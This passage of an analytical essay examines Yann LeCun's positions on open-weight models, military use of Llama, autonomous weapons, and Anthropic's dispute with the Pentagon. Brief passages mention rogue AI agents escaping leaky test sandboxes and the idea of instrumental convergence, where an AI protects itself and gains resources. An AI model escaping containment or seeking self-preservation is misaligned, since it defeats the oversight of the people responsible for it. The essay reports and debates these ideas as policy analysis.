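LeCun's reply about China is hard to reconcile with Clegg's claim that Llama strengthens American security. If the PLA could have switched to another model with little loss, the Pentagon could probably have done the same.

The Pentagon had other suppliers. At about the same time, Anthropic offered its Claude models to US defense and intelligence agencies through a Palantir platform, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts*. The Intercept had reported that US Africa Command had bought access to OpenAI's services through Microsoft. The Pentagon can also change suppliers. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 90 percent of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved away from Anthropic by September 2026, though this figure alone doesn't show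 how difficult or costly the move was.

LeCun and Clegg could still both be right. An agency that uses open weights doesn't depend on a supplier who can cut it off. The Pentagon would be wary of using a Chinese model for secret work, so it had fewer open models to choose from than the PLA, which could use both American and Chinese models. Llama could therefore be more useful to the Pentagon than to the PLA.

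That is a smaller benefit than the one Clegg described. He wrote that open source AI could help the United States "retain its technological edge", but both sides can download the same weights, so any American advantage has to come from something else, such as better engineers, secret data, secure computing or faster adoption. LeCun thought "everyone can profit" from published work. That is a good argument for openness, but it doesn't support the idea that openness favors one army.

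Clegg's argument about a global standard avoids this difficulty because it concerns which models the world builds on, not which ones the Pentagon runs. But the permission does little to help Llama become that standard. A software company in Indonesia has no reason to prefer a model because Lockheed Martin uses it, and its government might see that as a reason to avoid the model. Developers also have plenty of alternatives. Stanford HAI writes in an issue brief that China's open-weight models are spreading around the world because they are free to use and customize, which Meta also offered with Llama.

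## Autonomous weapons and defense work by AI companies

ChatBIT and Defense Llama answer questions for people, who then decide what to do, whereas an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. In 2015, before Llama existed, LeCun signed an open letter calling for a ban on some of these weapons. He has said little about autonomous weapons since.

### The 2015 letter

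AI researchers announced the letter at a conference on 28 July 2015, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, managed the signatures. Portside's *Autonomous Weapons* (2015) reproduces the letter with a selection of the signatories, including Hinton. It lists LeCun as a New York University professor and Facebook's director of AI research.

The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2016) predicted that autonomous weapons would be feasible within years and that an arms race would follow if any major power developed them. Because these weapons, unlike nuclear ones, need no rare materials, the signatories expected armies to mass-produce them and terrorists and dictators to get hold of them. The letter also said they would be ideal for assassinations and for killing members of a particular ethnic group.

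The signatories asked for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", which is much narrower than a ban on military AI. The word "offensive" seems to exclude defensive systems, such as a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles, and the letter's definition excludes cruise missiles and drones whose operators choose every target. The signatories did not say how much control is meaningful, which matters a great deal if a soldier has two seconds to approve a target that a computer has picked. They also wrote that AI could make battlefields safer, especially for civilians, and they did not ask anyone to stop publishing research or software. LeCun could therefore sign the letter and still support open models, or accept that Lockheed Martin uses Llama to write code.

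### What LeCun has said since

Two years later, in *Apprendre aux machines à penser*, an interview for a French security journal, LeCun (2017) said that companies obviously cannot foresee or control every misuse of their inventions. His example was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post pro-Nazi messages within a day. He did not discuss weapons.

LeCun gave his fullest known answer on autonomous weapons in an interview with Ford (2018) for *Architects of Intelligence*, a book of conversations with AI researchers. Asked whether he worried about military applications like autonomous weapons, he said, "Yes and no." He worried because people can build weapons with AI, but he completely disagreed with Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had also signed the letter and who described AI-powered weapons as weapons of mass destruction. LeCun expected armies to use AI for what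 they call surgical actions. Instead of bombing a building, they might send a drone to sedate the person they wanted to capture. He said this would make the military look more like the police, and he didn't think anyone could guess whether that would be good in the long term.

LeCun is right that one such drone is far less destructive than a nuclear bomb. But the usual argument for Russell's label is that if a weapon needs no operator, a small group can launch as many attacks as it has drones. Precision doesn't help the victims, and it may make things worse, since a weapon has to be precise to kill members of one ethnic group and spare everyone else.

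LeCun's example may not involve an autonomous weapon, because somebody has already chosen the person to capture and the drone only carries out that decision. He did not mention the letter or a ban, and Ford did not ask about either, so the interview is poor evidence that he had changed his mind about what he signed.

Some of his later remarks give little evidence of his views on military AI. The Next Web (2019) covered an online debate between AI experts, including LeCun and Russell, in which "killer robots" meant machines that turn on humanity. The debate was about instrumental convergence, the idea that a machine with almost any goal would try to protect itself and gain resources. On Twitter in July 2022, LeCun (2022) recommended a "good article" about how the war in Ukraine was pushing countries to adopt military AI faster, but he did not say whether he approved of this.

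LeCun came closer to the subject in May 2023, when the French magazine Le Point arranged a debate between him and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. In the transcript, *Yuval Noah Harari (Sapiens) versus Yann Le Cun (Meta) on artificial intelligence* (Grallet and Pons, 2023), LeCun said that people design nuclear weapons to kill, but design AI to make people smarter. His description of AI fits Llama, but not a system that picks targets. He also said that people can use a knife to cook or to kill. Harari answered that a knife can't decide whether to kill someone, which is the central problem with autonomous weapons. LeCun replied that people could say the same of every technological revolution, and talked about the printing press.

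LeCun and Harari also disagreed about whether democracies would win. LeCun predicted that countries that use AI to control their people would fall behind, as he said the Ottoman Empire had after prohibiting printing. Harari called this wishful thinking. He said Nazi Germany had led the West in rockets and jet aircraft, and had beaten France in 1940 although the economic balance favored France and Britain. Harari's argument is stronger on military matters, because a dictatorship that declines over a century can still invade its neighbors in the meantime.

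No statement by LeCun has turned up on Ukraine's use of drones, or on whether democracies should build autonomous weapons to defend themselves. His silence on autonomous weapons at the 2023 Senate hearing isn't evidence of his view, because the question went to Benjamin Jensen.

### Hinton and Bengio

Hinton has said much more. According to *‘Godfather of AI’ Says War in Ukraine Changed His View* (2026), he told NBC News in June 2026 that he used to think "we should try very hard to prevent lethal autonomous weapons", but that Ukraine had made the question much more complicated. TechBriefly (2026) quotes his reason: "Ukraine is surviving because of drones."

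The ban proposed in the 2015 letter excluded drones whose human operators make all the targeting decisions. Hinton's example is a good argument against banning all drones, but it counts against the proposed ban only to the extent that Ukraine needs drones that find and attack targets on their own, for instance because Russian jamming cuts the link to the operator.

Hinton has also argued that autonomous weapons would make it easier for rich countries to invade poor ones. In Briefly's *The godfather of AI says the tech is making war easier*, he says that rich countries hold back from such invasions because their citizens would come home in body bags, and that robots would remove this restraint. LeCun's surgical drones have the same drawback, since a government that can seize people abroad without risking soldiers will probably do it more often. Ukraine, by contrast, is a smaller country using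 cheap machines to hold off a larger one.

LeCun and Hinton hold fairly similar views on weapons. Both signed the 2015 letter and have since expressed mixed feelings, LeCun because he expects the weapons to be precise and Hinton because a country under attack may need them. In 2017, Bengio joined Hinton and other Canadian researchers in asking their government to support a ban. Bengio's dispute with LeCun over weapons is mainly about open models and biological or chemical weapons.

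LeCun disagrees with Hinton and Bengio far more about extinction than about autonomous weapons. Hinton and Bengio both signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. LeCun told TIME in January 2024 that the claim of an existential risk was "preposterous". Someone can accept his view and still want to ban autonomous weapons, because a cheap drone that hunts people is dangerous even if AI never tries to take over.

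### Anthropic and the Pentagon

AI companies have moved toward defense work since 2024. OpenAI dropped its ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024 without announcing it, according to GRIP (2026), a Belgian peace research institute. In February 2025, Google deleted the part of its AI principles that ruled out weapons and certain kinds of surveillance.

Anthropic also supplied the Pentagon, through Palantir, but kept limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a company statement that such weapons could not be relied on to show the judgment of professional troops, and that the necessary guardrails "don't exist today". The Pentagon insisted on "any lawful use" and threatened to label the company a supply chain risk, which it later did. After an appeals court ruled 2–1 on the label, Anthropic asked the full court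 to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

No comment by LeCun on this dispute has turned up, and it is hard to guess which side he would take. Anthropic's limit on weapons resembles the ban he called for in 2015, although Amodei objects only until the systems are reliable. But LeCun also dislikes companies deciding what others may do with AI. When he described Facebook's trouble with hate speech to Harari, he said the company lacked the legitimacy to decide for society and that democratic systems had to do it. The Pentagon could similarly argue that Anthropic lacks the legitimacy to limit the military's use of AI.

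He has often criticised Anthropic, but on other grounds. At the VivaTech fair in June 2026 he attacked its decision to give Mythos, a model that finds security flaws in software, only to selected companies. Maddyness reports that he saw "a great deal of arrogance" in the idea that only a few people can control AI. He accepted that AI tools involve risks that people must mitigate, but called restricting access to a few "nothing more than a form of control".

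### Cyberattacks and open weights

LeCun had already rejected AI-run cyberattacks as a reason to restrict open models. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its Claude model to carry out most of a spying campaign, and Senator Chris Murphy called for urgent regulation. LeCun replied on X that Murphy was being played by people who wanted to regulate open models out of existence. The hackers had used a closed model, so the case is weak evidence against open ones in particular. But Anthropic could detect the campaign and shut down the accounts because the model was closed.

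At VivaTech, LeCun compared the security fears to email, which brought spam and scams that people then fixed, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. Spam filters work because email providers stand between the sender and the recipient. A hospital running old software has no such protection, and it may take months to install a patch that an attacker can exploit in hours. Giving Mythos to defenders first was meant to help with this problem. LeCun's better argument is that a small group of large companies cannot fix everyone's software, and that the people left out need the tools too.

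Constantin (2026) reports in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* that in October 2026 LeCun blamed incidents with rogue AI agents on leaky sandboxes, the sealed environments in which companies test AI. He may well be right about accidents, but sandboxes don't help against an attacker who downloads a model and deliberately runs it without one.

The main objection to LeCun's position is that once a developer releases a model's weights, it cannot keep them from a weapon maker. Amodei made the general point to Congress in 2023, when he said that nobody can monitor or take back weights after release. When a video of this testimony circulated in November 2026, LeCun wrote on X that Amodei had always been "hyping the dangers so that open models would be made illegal" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*). Anthropic says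 it never sought a ban. Even if LeCun is right about Amodei's motives, that does not show that released weights can be recalled.

A stronger reply is that refusing a customer achieves little when the customer can use another supplier. The Pentagon moved most of its classified work away from Anthropic. TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026) reports that LeCun expected the American ban on foreigners using Anthropic's best models to have little effect. A weapon maker could turn to Chinese open models, as LeCun said ChatBIT's makers could have done.

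A drone also needs a system that recognises what its camera sees more than it needs a chatbot. LeCun developed convolutional networks, which can recognise images, and published the work decades ago. In 2018 he told Ford to expect three-dollar chips that could run such a network on a tenth of a watt, and looked forward to vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers that see where they are going. The same chip would suit a small drone. Keeping Llama's weights secret would have done little to keep this technology out of drones, so the objection, if it is sound, applies to published research as well as open weights.

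LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, makes that question more pressing because it builds world models, which predict the consequences of actions so that a machine can plan. He objects to language models in defense because they can't plan, but that objection would not apply to a working world model. *Who’s behind AMI Labs, Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ startup* quotes the company's list of intended uses, including industrial process control, robotics and healthcare "and beyond". French Tech Journal reports a partnership on physical and industrial AI with G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group. Neither article mentions defense, and no statement has turned up on whether AMI Labs would accept military customers. If it releases its models openly, as LeCun's record suggests it will, a weapon maker might be able to use them without becoming a customer.

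### Can rules on use bind armies?

LeCun wants to address misuse by regulating what people do with AI and leaving research alone. He told Ford that governments should regulate applications, as they already do with drugs and cars. He again favored regulating "a particular application rather than a technology" in an interview with Barthelemy (2021), *Facebook AI guru says regulate its use, not the tech*. In the debate with Harari, he said that products should be certified before they reach the market.

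This works for drugs because a regulator can keep a dangerous one off the market. With weapons, the government would be both regulator and customer, and it may badly want the product. The European Union's AI Act, the best-known law regulating AI by its uses, excludes defense entirely, as Constantin notes. Export controls can restrict whom a company sells to, but they don't stop a government from arming itself.

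A treaty could restrict how governments use AI, and the 2015 letter that LeCun signed offers the bans on chemical and biological weapons as a model. Those bans fit his distinction between research and its uses well, because chemists and biologists keep publishing while governments give up a particular use of their work. The ban the letter calls for is also the only rule LeCun is known to have supported that would apply directly to armies.

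A ban on autonomous weapons would be harder to enforce than a ban on chemical weapons. Inspectors can look for stockpiles of nerve gas, but a drone that waits for an operator's approval may look identical to one that doesn't, and an army could remove the approval step with a software update. A treaty would also do little to stop a terrorist group from building its own drones with open models and cheap parts. Governments could still control explosives or punish the group afterwards, but a rule on use would not keep the group from getting the software.
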